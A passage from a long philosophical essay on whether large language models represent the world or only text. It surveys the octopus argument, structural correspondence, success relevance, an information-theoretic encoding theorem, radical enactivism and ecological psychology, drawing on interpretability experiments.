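Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence for representation is strong, though they leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They grant that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions for representation to some degree. A larger difficulty is that a model could meet most of these conditions by representing only text. Its activations carry information about which words occur together, that information affects the output, and training on text selects for it. Even the structural evidence is ambiguous, because the way people use colour words reflects the relations between colours.

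Budding (2025) instead uses the idea of tacit knowledge in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* An old-fashioned expert system knows explicitly that Paris is the capital of France, because a programmer has put the statement in its database. At the other extreme, a system may only behave as if it followed a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly conforms to the rule "pointy ears mean cat", but equally to "slit pupils mean cat", so its success doesn't reveal which rule, if either, describes its workings. The philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990 that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if no one wrote the rule into it, but the rule describes an internal structure that guides its behaviour. He set three constraints. Roughly, the internal states must have meanings (semantic description), they must have their effects through properties that correspond to those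 meanings (syntactic structure), and a single mechanism must be responsible for all the cases the rule covers (causal systematicity).

Davies doubted that neural networks could meet these constraints, but Budding argues that current language models can. One of her examples is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a network's stored association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to replace Paris with Berlin. The network then wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. A list of stock phrases about the Eiffel Tower would not adapt like this, so the result is good evidence that one internal structure was used to produce many different sentences. But it doesn't settle what the structure is about, because an association between "Eiffel Tower" and the words that usually surround "Berlin" could have produced the same result.

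### The octopus and the catapult

Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment is the classic argument that a model trained only on text cannot represent things. The octopus listens in on two islanders through an underwater cable and then impersonates one of them. According to the argument, it can connect signals only with other signals, because it has never seen the things the islanders talk about. Its limits should show when one islander invents a catapult and starts talking about it, because the octopus has no earlier messages about catapults to imitate and has never encountered the things a catapult is made of.

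As Williams notes, the argument is strongest if a state can be about a thing only through causal or informational contact with it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that language models do have indirect causal contact with cats. Cats cause people to write about cats, and what people write shapes the model's activations. A thing also doesn't have to cause the state that represents it. A barometer reading represents a coming storm, though neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Williams is less optimistic about this approach. People constantly write about things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is near the writer.

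Goldstein and Levinstein's more interesting reply is that the octopus could form hypotheses. Scientists infer what microscopic things are like from the patterns they produce, and a clever enough octopus might infer what sort of world would produce these messages. Shai and colleagues' networks did something like this when they recovered the hidden states behind their training sequences. In that experiment, though, the researchers had built the hidden process themselves, and it generated the sequences directly. Text about coconuts comes from writers who have their own opinions, so a model that worked out what produces its training text might track what people believe about coconuts. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that direct evidence of such hypotheses in language models is limited, and they have no firm view on what the octopus can represent.

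### Correspondences are cheap

Structural theories of representation seem to offer a reply to the octopus argument, since a map can match a city whether or not the mapmaker has been there. Williams accepts for the sake of argument that structural correspondence can ground content, then asks what else a model trained only on text would need in order to represent the world.

His main example from biology is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. Each place cell there is most active when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots excite each other strongly. The pattern of connections therefore corresponds to the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain runs this network "offline" and uses the connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

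Language models also contain such correspondences. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produced in three models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with the positions of the colours in a standard three-dimensional colour space. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant.

A match like this proves little by itself, because it could arise by chance. Distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, but nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. Chance is unlikely to explain the match for colour words. A more plausible alternative is that the activations correspond to how people use words such as "turquoise" and "navy", and that this usage corresponds to the colours. The match with the colours themselves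 would then be a side effect. The same worry applies to the maps that Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2.

Williams holds that a correspondence grounds content only if the system exploits it. Exploitation requires causal sensitivity, which means that the relations among the internal states affect later processing. If neurons differed slightly in colour and their shades happened to line up with something in the environment, the shades would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. Exploitation also requires success relevance, which means that the system does better at its task when its internal structure matches the outside structure more closely.

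His evidence for causal sensitivity comes from a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They gave language models a question about the capital of France, with the answer, and then asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the models added a vector (a list of numbers) to their activations, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers extracted this vector and added it in other contexts, it changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu".

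Williams extends this, "somewhat speculatively", to a mechanism that would exploit a relation. Suppose activations were pairs of numbers, with France at (2, 1) and Paris at (2, 4). The step from country to capital is then (0, 3). If Poland is at (5, 1), the same step leads to (5, 4), where Warsaw would be. A network that worked out the step from the French example and applied it to Poland would be sensitive to a relation between points, not just to the points.

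The evidence for this is patchy. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and it often moved the right city up the model's ranking without making it the answer. It failed less often on some other tasks, such as turning verbs into the past tense. Merullo and colleagues also showed only that adding the vector matters, not that the network computes it by comparing France with Paris. Even if the network does, the vector could correspond either to the relation between countries and capitals or to the relation between the words for them.

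### Warsaw or Kraków

Williams uses success relevance to decide whether models represent the world or text, which requires knowing what counts as success. Suppose Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a short while hardly anyone hears the news and people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. Without retraining, a language model also keeps answering "Warsaw".

Suppose Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw, but people's writing has not changed and a model still names Warsaw as the capital. The answer is wrong if the model's task is to say what the capital is, but correct if its task is to predict the most likely next word. The model's activations are the same under both descriptions of the task, so they can't show which description is right.

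Williams looks to the model's history for the answer. He follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts an outcome as a success for a system if outcomes of that kind helped to establish or preserve the system's behaviour. They can do so through evolution, through learning from feedback, or by helping an individual to survive. Frogs snap at small, black, flying things, and they have kept the habit because those things were usually flies. A frog that catches a small, black, flying pellet has therefore failed.

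Pretraining favours a likely continuation even when it is false. True continuations are often likely, but on Williams's account their likelihood, not their truth, shaped the model. A model with no further training is therefore a text predictor, and "Warsaw" remains the right answer for it.

Training on human ratings can change this. A rater will mark down an answer because they know it is false, so truth helps shape the model's behaviour, much as flies helped shape the frog's. The model can thus acquire the task of answering questions correctly, and its answer of "Warsaw" after the move to Kraków is then a mistake.

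The contrast is less sharp than Williams makes it. A rater who hasn't heard about Kraków will reward "Warsaw", just as a writer who hasn't heard will write it. Both are usually right about Poland because the facts have reached them, and both pass on their errors. One could say that raters reward whatever they believe, and that the next-token objective already depends on the truth through the people who wrote the text. Williams can answer that raters judge what a response means and whether it is true, while the training program only checks whether a token matches. That difference seems real, but it supports a weaker conclusion, that ratings make truth part of the standard to the extent that raters can recognise it.

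Knowing a model's task also doesn't tell us what its internal states represent. A pure text predictor might contain an accurate record of capitals and use it to predict the mistakes of a writer with poor geography, and a model whose task is to tell the truth might rely on word associations that usually give the right answer. Williams therefore proposes an experiment using cities that people often mention together with a country but that aren't its capital, such as Sydney with Australia and Lagos with Nigeria. An experimenter could adjust a model's activations to fit the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the pairs that occur together in text, and see which change improves performance more. Performance here means the accuracy of next-token probabilities for a text predictor and the number of true answers for a question answerer.

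Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023 with two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the models' activations, then pushed the activations towards or away from the correct coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming a city's country, while pushing them closer helped only a little, perhaps because the models were already near their best. This goes further than Gurnee and Tegmark's work on single neurons, because it varied how well a whole internal map fitted the world. But Williams points out that neither model was trained on human ratings, so by his standard the researchers should have measured the accuracy of the models' probabilities, not the truth of their answers. He also notes that they didn't test the rival structure, which words occur together, so the experiment can't show which of the two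 the models exploit.

### Checked answers and tools

On Williams's approach, reinforcement learning that rewards automatically checked results may tie success to the world more firmly than ratings do, depending on the check. If a model is rewarded for writing a program that passes its tests, the reward depends on what the program does when it runs, not on which program people would probably have written or whether a rater likes it. There is a good case that this model's task involves something besides text, though only the behaviour of programs and not the position of cities. Weak tests would also reward the model for a program that passes them without doing what it should.

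Other checks add much less. If the checker compares the model's answer with a stored list of capitals, it will keep rewarding "Warsaw" after the move until someone updates the list, just like the rater who hasn't heard the news.

A model that can search the web may find a government notice about Kraków and answer correctly without any retraining. Its input then depends partly on what has happened in Poland and partly on the search query it wrote. Williams limits his argument to text-bound models and treats systems that act in a web browser as an intermediate case. He also mentions SayCan, which connects a language model to a robot. When someone says they have spilled a drink, SayCan breaks the request into steps such as finding a sponge and going to the spill. The octopus argument is much weaker against a system like that, because the system's success depends on a real sponge.

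But a tool can also reduce the need for an internal record. If the search result contains the word "Kraków", the model only has to copy it, much as CodeLlama could look up the contents of a box in its prompt. A model may therefore perform a task about the world without exploiting any internal structure that corresponds to it. Training on checked results and access to tools help answer Williams's question about what counts as success, but researchers still have to intervene on the activations to find out what that success depends on.

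### Which differences in the world training preserves

A more mathematical approach asks which facts about the world a model needs to keep apart in order to predict text well. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives an exact answer for an idealised case. There is a finite set of possible states of the world, and each state determines how likely every next token is in every context. An encoding gives each state a code, and it may give several states the same code. The best possible prediction error with a given encoding is

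*L*\* = *H*(*Y* | *C*, *W*) + E[JS],

where *Y* is the next token, *C* the context and *W* the state of the world. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even for a predictor that knew the exact state. The second, an average over contexts and codes, is the price of giving several states the same code. JS stands for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the next-token probabilities differ among those states. The price is zero only if the merged states lead to the same probabilities in practically every context that occurs in training.

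Poland's capital could be Warsaw in one possible state of the world and Kraków in another. If the difference is kept secret, both states produce the same text, and a model can represent them identically without predicting any worse. But suppose the states are equally likely, and in one of every 1,000 contexts the next token is certain to be "Warsaw" in the first state and "Kraków" in the second. A model that represents the states identically can do no better than give each city 50% in that context. Its loss is one bit higher there than that of a model that distinguishes them, or 0.001 bits higher on average across all contexts.

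Such a small gain in prediction may not justify a more detailed encoding. Dalla Riva adds a penalty, *β*, for each bit of detail in the encoding, and shows that separating two groups of states is worthwhile only if it improves prediction by more than *β* times the extra detail. Telling two equally likely states apart takes one bit, so in this example it is worthwhile only if *β* is below 0.001. The penalty stands in for whatever preference for simplicity real training has, and Dalla Riva does not claim that real training minimises this penalised objective. But the result suggests that we should expect mistakes on differences that rarely affect the next token.

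Further training can make a model represent some of these differences. Suppose each kind of training separates two states to some degree, and a model keeps them apart only if the average separation, weighted by each kind's share of the mix, is above a threshold. If the separation is 0.01 under next-token prediction and 0.41 under later training, and the threshold is 0.05, the later training must make up more than (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.41 − 0.01), or 10%, of the mix. Dalla Riva suggests the validity of a piece of mathematics and the correctness of code as examples, since developers care a great deal about both but they may have only a faint effect on the next token.

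He tested parts of the theory on very small networks. Networks trained on English, French and German predicted Italian and Finnish text less well, and did worse still on the undeciphered Voynich manuscript. In another experiment, he varied how much of the program code in the training text had its brackets intact, then measured how much better a network predicted real code than the same code with its brackets shuffled. With no brackets in training, the difference was −0.002. It rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the code had brackets, and to 0.78 when all of it did. The networks received no labels for balanced code, so next-token prediction alone was enough to make them sensitive to whether brackets were balanced.

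These experiments support the mathematics, but their "world" consists of languages and brackets, so they don't show that a network represents anything beyond text. The theorem doesn't show this either, because it groups states of the world by the text they produce. A model that tracked only patterns in text would satisfy it as well as one that tracked Poland. Dalla Riva also uses "encoding" to describe which states lead to different predictions, not a particular set of activations, so the theorem doesn't identify a vehicle.

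Dalla Riva proves that if a model with fixed weights responds identically to the evidence for two states of the world in every context, no prompt can make it distinguish them. The proof assumes a fixed way of turning each state into text for the model to read. A search tool supplies different text, so it can reveal a difference that the old evidence left out, such as the move to Kraków.

The theorem's most important limit for Williams's purposes is that it determines which states a model must distinguish, but not how far apart their codes should be. A model could give every city its own code and predict text perfectly, yet have nothing in its activations that resembles a map. If Llama-2's activations do place cities roughly where they are on the globe, the need to distinguish the cities is not enough to explain that arrangement.

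## The enactivist case against content in language models

Williams asks whether a model's activations are about the world or about text. Hutto and Myin would reject both answers. They hold that tracking something, however reliably, doesn't give a state content, whether in a network, a toad or a rat. Other enactivists argue that a language model is a tool with nothing at stake, so it can't know anything. The two arguments often appear together, but different people hold them. The philosopher Alva Noë, who co-wrote a short statement of the argument about tools, has explained why Hutto and Myin's position doesn't persuade him.

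### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin (2013), in *Radicalizing enactivism*, put a problem to anyone who believes that all minds contain content and wants a scientific account of it. They call it the hard problem of content, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A scientific account can build content only out of covariation, structural correspondence and biological function.
2. Covariation and correspondence don't amount to truth or reference.
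3. Biological function explains which things an organism should respond to, but not the description under which it represents them.
4. Scientists can explain the responses themselves without mentioning content.
5. Basic cognition, the kind that doesn't depend on language, therefore has no content.

A tree illustrates the second premise. The number of rings in its trunk covaries with its age. In a year of odd weather a tree may grow two rings, and anyone who counts them will then get its age wrong, but the tree itself hasn't made a mistake. As a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, a reliable link between a state and a thing lets us predict when the state will occur, but not work out what it means. Structural correspondences don't settle what a state means either, because nature is full of them and they come with no standard of correctness.

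A function does supply a standard, since a toad's visual system does its job badly when the toad snaps at a pellet. But thoughts also present things in a particular way. Someone who doesn't know that Warsaw is the capital of Poland can believe that Warsaw lies on the Vistula without believing that the Polish capital does. Natural selection isn't sensitive to this feature of thought, which philosophers call intensionality. If every small, dark, moving thing in the toad's pond was an edible insect, then toads that caught one also caught the other, and nothing in their evolutionary history settles whether the toad's state represents an insect, food or a dark speck. Hutto and Myin conclude that the state is directed at the insect without representing it as anything.

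The argument transfers easily to interpretability. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) quotes a passage in which Hutto and Myin list three properties that the states behind basic cognition plausibly have: external features reliably cause them, they tend to produce certain effects, and selection kept them because of both. Othello-GPT's record of the board has much the same properties. It covaries with the board, it affects the predicted moves, and training favoured it because it improved the predictions.

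So Hutto and Myin can accept every measurement in those experiments, but they would deny that the activations represent that there is a black disc on E6. After researchers edit the activations, the network predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game. A researcher who compares the edited activations with the actual board can call them false, but on Hutto and Myin's view the network is only responding as it would to a different game.

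### Does function fall short?

Mann and Pain reply that the hard problem combines the demand that contentful states can be true or false with the demand that they represent things under a description. They think teleosemantics meets the first demand and needn't meet the second.

Their answer to the first relies on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who explains content through senders and receivers that have adapted to each other. When a honey bee finds nectar, it dances, and the other bees fly where the dance directs them. Their flight does its job only if there is food there. The receivers' job therefore fixes a rule, *m*, that assigns each dance *s* the condition *m*(*s*) under which flying in response would succeed. The dance is true if *m*(*s*) holds and false otherwise.

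This rule differs from a correlation, which is a statistic over many dances. In a season when nine dances in ten led to empty flowers, the correlation would be weak, but the rule would be unchanged, and those failed dances would be false. So Hutto and Myin's second premise may well be right about covariation without affecting a theory of this kind.

Othello-GPT seems to fit the pattern. Its early layers produce activations and its later layers use them to predict moves, which works only if the activations match the board. Applying the pattern to a network assumes that training can give part of it a function, as evolution does for a bee. Landau and Keren point out that theories grounding content only in evolutionary history will struggle with language models, which have none. They compare language models to Swampman, a philosophers' example of an exact duplicate of a person that comes into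 being by chance. Nicholas Shea, whose account Williams follows, accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first. The case for content is stronger for a trained network, because it has a history in which some of its responses succeeded and others failed.

On the second demand, philosophers usually use descriptions to explain how someone can learn that the morning star is the evening star, when both are Venus. Millikan offers an explanation without them. If hers works, the third premise is true but harmless, since a state could represent Venus without representing it as anything in particular.

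Evidence from Othello-GPT also suggests that the third premise is less secure for networks than for toads. Given whose turn it is, "black" and "white" describe the same board as "mine" and "yours", but the network stores the board in a form that fits "mine" and "yours" much better. The structure of a vehicle can therefore narrow down the possible descriptions of its content where the history of selection can't. It still leaves more than one, because "mine" covers the same discs as "placed or last flipped by the player about to move", apart from any starting discs that nobody has flipped yet.

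Hutto and Myin also argue that content would have no causal effects. An edit to Othello-GPT changes the prediction because it changes some numbers, so adding that the numbers are about square E6 seems to explain nothing more. Raleigh, in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, answers that the same reasoning threatens every science above fundamental physics. A rise in interest rates can explain why people buy fewer houses, even though physics covers every particle involved, and Hutto and Myin don't want to give up explanations of that sort. In the Othello case, the description is clearly useful, because treating the numbers as a record of the board let researchers predict which moves the network would favour, even on boards that no legal game can produce.

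Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, offers a more conciliatory enactivist response, treating the content of brain states as a tool scientists use to build models rather than an intrinsic property of those states. On this view, nobody has to explain how nature produces content, so the hard problem disappears. But "this activation represents E6" then becomes partly a remark about what helps researchers.

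### Training on the language of others

Hutto and Myin accept that some thinking has content, which *Evolving Enactivism* traces to social practices that involve public symbols. When a child calls a horse a dog, other people correct the word, and the child learns to hold words to a standard that doesn't depend on what the child feels sure of. On their account, people who have mastered such practices can think thoughts that are true or false.

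On this view, a rat has no content even though it spends its life finding its way around. Language models are harder to classify because they have never moved through an environment but have learned from an enormous number of sentences by people whose thoughts do have content. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) treats such models as a test case because they are the first highly sophisticated systems to arise without anything like perception, childhood or evolution. It is an open question whether states that encode the statistics of text are also contents that a system can work with.

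Hutto and Myin's two books appeared before ChatGPT, and one can extend their account either to grant it content or to deny it content. Raleigh provides material for granting it, using an example from Daniel Dennett. The numerals on a calculator's display mean something only because people count and do sums. A physical duplicate that formed by chance in outer space would calculate nothing. But given the human practice, an engineer can usefully say that one part of the calculator carries the one and another stores an earlier result. These parts have derived content, as printed sentences do, and Raleigh sees no reason to think that derived content is any less real. He argues that if social practice is the source of content, it could give content to states inside a brain in the same way.

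The calculator is a close match for Claude's work on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, in which a direction for the intermediate result 42 became active. Human arithmetic determines the right intermediate result, so a direction for 43 would have been a mistake by that standard. One difference is that engineers chose what each part of a calculator would do, while nobody assigned a direction to 42 and researchers had to find it. That makes it harder to establish what the direction does, but design doesn't seem essential to having content, since printed sentences don't get their meaning from the engineer of the printing press.

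Opponents of inheritance argue that content belongs to those who take part in the practice, and that a language model only processes the text they produce. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, develops a view of this kind from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of language games and Robert Brandom's account of meaning, in which speakers keep track of one another's commitments. On this view, a person who asserts something takes on a commitment that others can challenge, and bears the consequences if it fails. Fenoglio argues that in a conversation between a person and a language model, only the person does any of this. The person decides whether an answer is correct, takes responsibility for using it, and gives it whatever standing it has.

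Models do change their answers when challenged, and raters' judgements do change the models' weights. Fenoglio expects this, and it doesn't change his view, because his criterion is a position in a practice, not a kind of behaviour. No behavioural evidence could meet that criterion, which he says is intended. He leaves open whether future institutions might give AI systems such a position.

Fenoglio's position is coherent, and he is probably right that nobody can hold a present-day model to account for a false statement as they would a witness. But his position can't be used against a particular interpretability result, because it applies equally whatever the network contains. Neither a model with a perfect internal map nor one with a jumble of word associations could be held to account in this way. Fenoglio's criterion bears directly on whether an output is an assertion. To apply it to whether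 an internal state can be wrong about a city, he needs the further premise that only someone who can make assertions can have such states. Hutto and Myin accept something close to that premise, but most of their opponents don't.

Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023), in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, take a position between these. They argue that much of the meaning of words is embedded in common patterns of use, so a model can learn the outlines of those patterns without understanding anything. Written words are only part of how people use language, though, so their statistics reflect only part of the meaning. In a separate paper, *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes the situation in which people use words from the "co-text", the words around them. A model computes only on co-text. On this view, that works remarkably well because people produced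 the co-text while making sense of situations, which gave it a meaningful structure that the model can inherit without their understanding.

Inheritance also favours different models from those with the best experimental evidence. Othello-GPT has the most convincing internal record, but its training data contained no human language. Edits to internal states succeed far less reliably in Claude, which is the strongest candidate for inheriting content from human language. Someone who accepts Hutto and Myin's account and allows inheritance might therefore have to say that Claude's unreliable "spider" direction has content and Othello-GPT's nearly perfect board does not. This strange result is a reason to doubt that content depends on sharing in public language.

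### Korbak and the problem of getting started

Korbak (2019), in *Unsupervised learning and the natural origins of content*, used neural language models to argue against radical enactivism. He was answering an objection to predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives the world by constantly guessing its next sensory input and correcting the guess. Clark, who defends the theory, had said that prediction lets the brain pull itself up by its own bootstraps, in a "bootstrap heaven". Hutto called this bootstrap hell. He and Myin argue that if the brain's guesses are hypotheses about the world, it seems to need contentful states before it can make the first one.

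Korbak replies that learning without labels can arrive at contentful states. A language model is at least a good illustration of how such learning starts, because it can guess without already having contents. Its weights are random at first, so it has no hypotheses about anything, but it still makes a prediction. That prediction is terrible, and training improves it.

He also uses the signalling games of the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In the simplest version, a sender sees whether it is raining and shows a red or a blue card. A receiver sees only the card and takes either an umbrella or a sun hat. Both players gain if the choice suits the weather. At the start, neither card means anything and the players choose at random, so they succeed half the time. Suppose each player has a set of urns, each with one ball for each option, draws a ball to decide what to do, and adds another ball of the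 same kind after every success. If rain and sun are equally likely, the players are certain to reach a perfect code in the long run, with one colour for rain and the other for sun.

Skyrms measures what a signal conveys by how much it changes the probability of each state. If the players have settled on red for rain, a red card raises the probability of rain from ½ to 1, which gives

log₂ [*P*(rain | red) / *P*(rain)] = log₂ (1 / ½) = 1 bit.

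This alone won't convince Hutto and Myin. The measure is a form of covariation and the urns add a history of success, so the game uses only what they have already called insufficient. It also has the problem they raise about descriptions, because the red card could mean "it is raining" or "take the umbrella", and the players' behaviour fits both equally well. The players don't learn without labels either, since they find out each time whether they succeeded.

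Korbak's second charge is harder to answer. Hutto and Myin say that content arose when creatures without content developed the right social practices. Those creatures must have first responded to one another without meaning anything, and consequences would have shaped their responses, much as in the signalling game. If that process can produce content in a community, it is unclear why a similar process can't produce it in a network under training. Other critics make the point more generally, calling the hard problem a universal acid that undermines Hutto and Myin's own account along with everyone else's.

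Hutto and Myin answer in *Evolving Enactivism* that a problem can be impossible to solve with one set of resources and solvable with another. Their rivals use only covariation, correspondence and biological function, whereas Hutto and Myin also draw on anthropology, developmental psychology and other sciences. They also deny that their account is circular. It would be circular if joining a practice required cognition, all cognition were directed at things, and all directedness involved content. They reject the third claim, arguing that a creature can be directed at an insect or a companion without representing it.

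This removes the circle, but it doesn't explain what social practice adds. Adding more sciences helps only if one of them identifies the step at which mutual correction turns into truth and falsehood. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticised the 2013 book for saying little about how language and shared practice support content while holding rival theories to a very high standard. Raleigh finds few details in the later work too. He describes a 2015 paper by Hutto and Glenda Satne, meant to fill the gap, as a gesture towards a future account in which people tend to copy one another, teach, and enforce norms. Heras-Escribano (2025), in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, agrees that there is a problem and proposes to solve it by combining ecological psychology with social norms that don't themselves describe anything.

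The obvious candidate for the missing ingredient is a standard outside the individual. Someone else can look at the horse and see that the word "dog" was wrong. But training also applies a standard from outside the network, such as the next token in a text, the result of running a program or a rater's verdict. A radical enactivist could insist that the learner must come to accept the standard and apply it to others. That may be right, but it needs an argument, and it goes well beyond the claim that covariation isn't truth.

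### Tools with nothing at stake

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul ask in what sense a system trained mainly to predict the next word can know anything. They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", the ability to perform certain tasks, including linguistic ones. How close this comes to the ordinary "worldly" knowledge that people have depends on how far it incorporates world models. Yildirim and Paul suggest that a language model may reflect a compromise, because structured world models are resource-intensive to use and many common tasks don't need them.

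In *LLMs don't know anything*, a two-page reply published in 2024, Goddu, Noë and Thompson write that a map does not know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. People make and use these tools for their own purposes, and any knowledge involved belongs to the people. The paper treats a language model the same way, as a model of something, built to serve our interests. It performs only our tasks, and its answers are true and relevant only by our standards.

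Goddu and colleagues also object to the term "instrumental knowledge". Psychologists use it for what an animal learns from the link between its own actions and their outcomes, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever produces food. Such knowledge is about what makes a difference to an outcome, and Goddu and colleagues hold that no amount of prediction can supply it. In their example, someone who repeatedly sees lights on a wall in the order green, yellow, red can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the pattern, or what would change it.

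An example shows what is right about this. Suppose each of the traffic light's three colours lasts equally long. Someone who sees red on the wall can infer that the traffic light is red, so *P*(light red | wall red) = 1. If the same person covers the window and shines a red torch on the wall, the red patch gives no information about the traffic light, so *P*(light red | do(wall red)) = ⅓. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, "do" marks something brought about instead of merely observed. No one could tell from a complete record of both sets of colours whether the traffic light causes the patch or the patch controls the traffic light, because the two possibilities differ only in what would happen if someone interfered.

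However, text differs from that kind of record because it contains many reports of people interfering with things and what happens next, such as when an engineer cuts the power to a traffic light. A model that predicts such reports well has to distinguish causes from mere correlates, at least where people write about them. Goddu and colleagues acknowledge that children's understanding of causes develops from experience of other people's purposeful actions as well as their own. Reading about an action is different from seeing it, but this makes it harder to hold that only one's own interventions count.

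Their argument is weaker still against models that act. During reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a model can run its program, read the error message and try again, so the outcome depends on what the model did. If it changes one line and a failing test then passes, that is evidence about what the line does, which no collection of finished programs could provide in the same way. This is close to the example of the lever and the food, and it should count as a source of instrumental knowledge by Goddu and colleagues' own definition. The actions mostly affect computers, and once training ends, their results usually change only the text the model reads next and not its weights, but such a model still does more than predict.

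The remaining objection is that the model's tasks are ours. That alone can't rule out knowledge, since a sheepdog performs the farmer's task and knows a good deal about sheep. The difference must be that the dog also has a life of its own. This idea is central for enactivists who start from biology. A living thing has to keep exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings or it will die, so some things are good for it and others bad. They call its activity in light of that difference "sense-making". Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, conclude that models such as ChatGPT aren't agents in this demanding sense, because they don't produce and maintain themselves through their own activity and their goals come from others.

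Reinforcement learning does little to change this. Reward alters a model's weights, but a model that earns no reward doesn't die, as an organism does without food, and developers choose what to reward. If having a stake means that one's existence depends on one's own success, then current models have no stake.

It's less clear what follows about representation. Imagine two copies of a network with the same weights. One runs on a server, and the other controls a robot that has to find a charging point before its battery is empty. Given the same input, both copies have the same activations and respond to edits in the same way. If stakes are necessary for content, then only the robot's network represents the charging point, and no experiment on the activations could reveal the difference. Some theories of content accept this kind of consequence, because they make content depend on history or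 surroundings. But defenders of the stakes requirement still have to explain what stakes add to the standard of success that training already provides, and the comparison with a map doesn't explain this. A map represents a city, and can be wrong about it, without knowing anything or having a stake in anything. Goddu and colleagues have a strong case that present-day models aren't knowers in the way that people are, but their map example, taken at face value, leaves room for world models inside them.

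*Sense-Making Reconsidered* raises the difficulty from an enactivist position. Theories of embodied cognition had long held that a system without a living perspective couldn't acquire the linguistic competence that language models now display. Enactivists must therefore accept either that language models make sense of things in their own way or that such competence doesn't require sense-making. The paper defends the first option and attributes a new, technological kind of embodiment to the models. It argues that the second would threaten the enactivist claim that human cognition is bound up with lived experience, a claim Thompson defends in a 2024 book with Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser.

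The second option seems to require enactivists to give up less. People may depend on lived experience to become competent speakers, while a network reaches similar competence from text written by people with such experience. Enactivists would lose a prediction about what machines can't do, but they could keep their account of how humans become competent.

### Language as something people do

Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann dispute the idea that a language model has mastered language. On their enactive view, language is an embodied, participatory and precarious activity. Two people who talk adjust their timing, tone and gestures to each other, and the conversation can break down or hurt one of them. A transcript records the words but little of this. Birhane and McGann therefore reject two assumptions they find behind large claims about language models: that a language is a complete thing that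 can be modeled in full, and that data can capture all of it.

Stephen Downes objects on his blog that he knows nobody who holds either assumption. He may be right about careful researchers, but people often infer mastery of language from fluent output, and Birhane and McGann give good reasons not to. Those reasons don't undermine a narrower claim about internal states, because a record of a board or a sum can guide what a network does without being embodied or participatory.

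Other writers who treat language as practice are more interested in why the models work. *LLMs and the Human Condition* (2024) describes human intelligence as mainly an ecology of practices, which belong to communities more than to individual minds. If that is right, a system that picks up the practices from text could do something useful without much of a mind of its own. Noller (2025) sees AI as a part of human cognitive life that shapes people's practices and is shaped by them. Both views fit the idea of a model as a tool, though a much more active one than a map.

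The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz draws a far more radical conclusion in his May 2026 essay, *LLMs show language does not describe reality*. He argues that the success of language models shows that language can generate its own continuation without any connection to the world. A model gives each word a position in a high-dimensional space, defined only by its relation to the other words, and "there is no content at the address". He thinks that human language works in much the same way, and that its meaning lies in the further language, images and coordinated action it produces. According to the blog post *Computation and its Connotations*, Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines* also treats language models as relevant to understanding language itself. The post welcomes the book as a revival of structuralism, the view that signs get their value from their relations to other signs.

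Barenholtz imagines clay tablets in an unknown script. Someone finds an algorithm that predicts the right side of each tablet from the left, but this brings nobody closer to knowing what the symbols mean. Suppose, though, that the tablets record games of Othello. An algorithm that reliably predicts legal moves would need to keep track of the discs somehow, and the Othello experiments show that a network can learn to do this from the symbols alone. An archaeologist who probed and edited such a network could work out that the game has a board of 64 squares and that discs can pass from one player to the other. Predicting the symbols and finding out what they describe would then be related tasks, at least for a script of that kind.

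## Whether competent behaviour requires an internal model

A network that predicts legal Othello moves seems to need some record of the discs. Researchers disagree about whether, more generally, anything that copes well with its surroundings must contain a model of them. Ecological psychologists, some roboticists and dynamical theorists of the mind say it need not, while others have published theorems meant to prove that it must.

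### Using the world instead of a model

James Gibson, who founded ecological psychology, thought that the light reaching a moving animal already carries most of the information the animal needs. The animal has to detect this information, but it doesn't have to rebuild the scene from scanty clues. Catching a ball is a standard example. A ball of width *w* at distance *d* takes up an angle of about *θ* = *w*/*d* in the catcher's view. If it approaches at speed *v*, the angle grows at a rate of *wv*/*d*². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

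*θ* / (d*θ*/d*t*) = *d* / *v*,

which is the time until the ball arrives. A ball that looks 2° wide and grows by 1° per second is two seconds away. Someone who responds to this ratio can close their hand at the right moment without knowing the ball's size, distance or speed.

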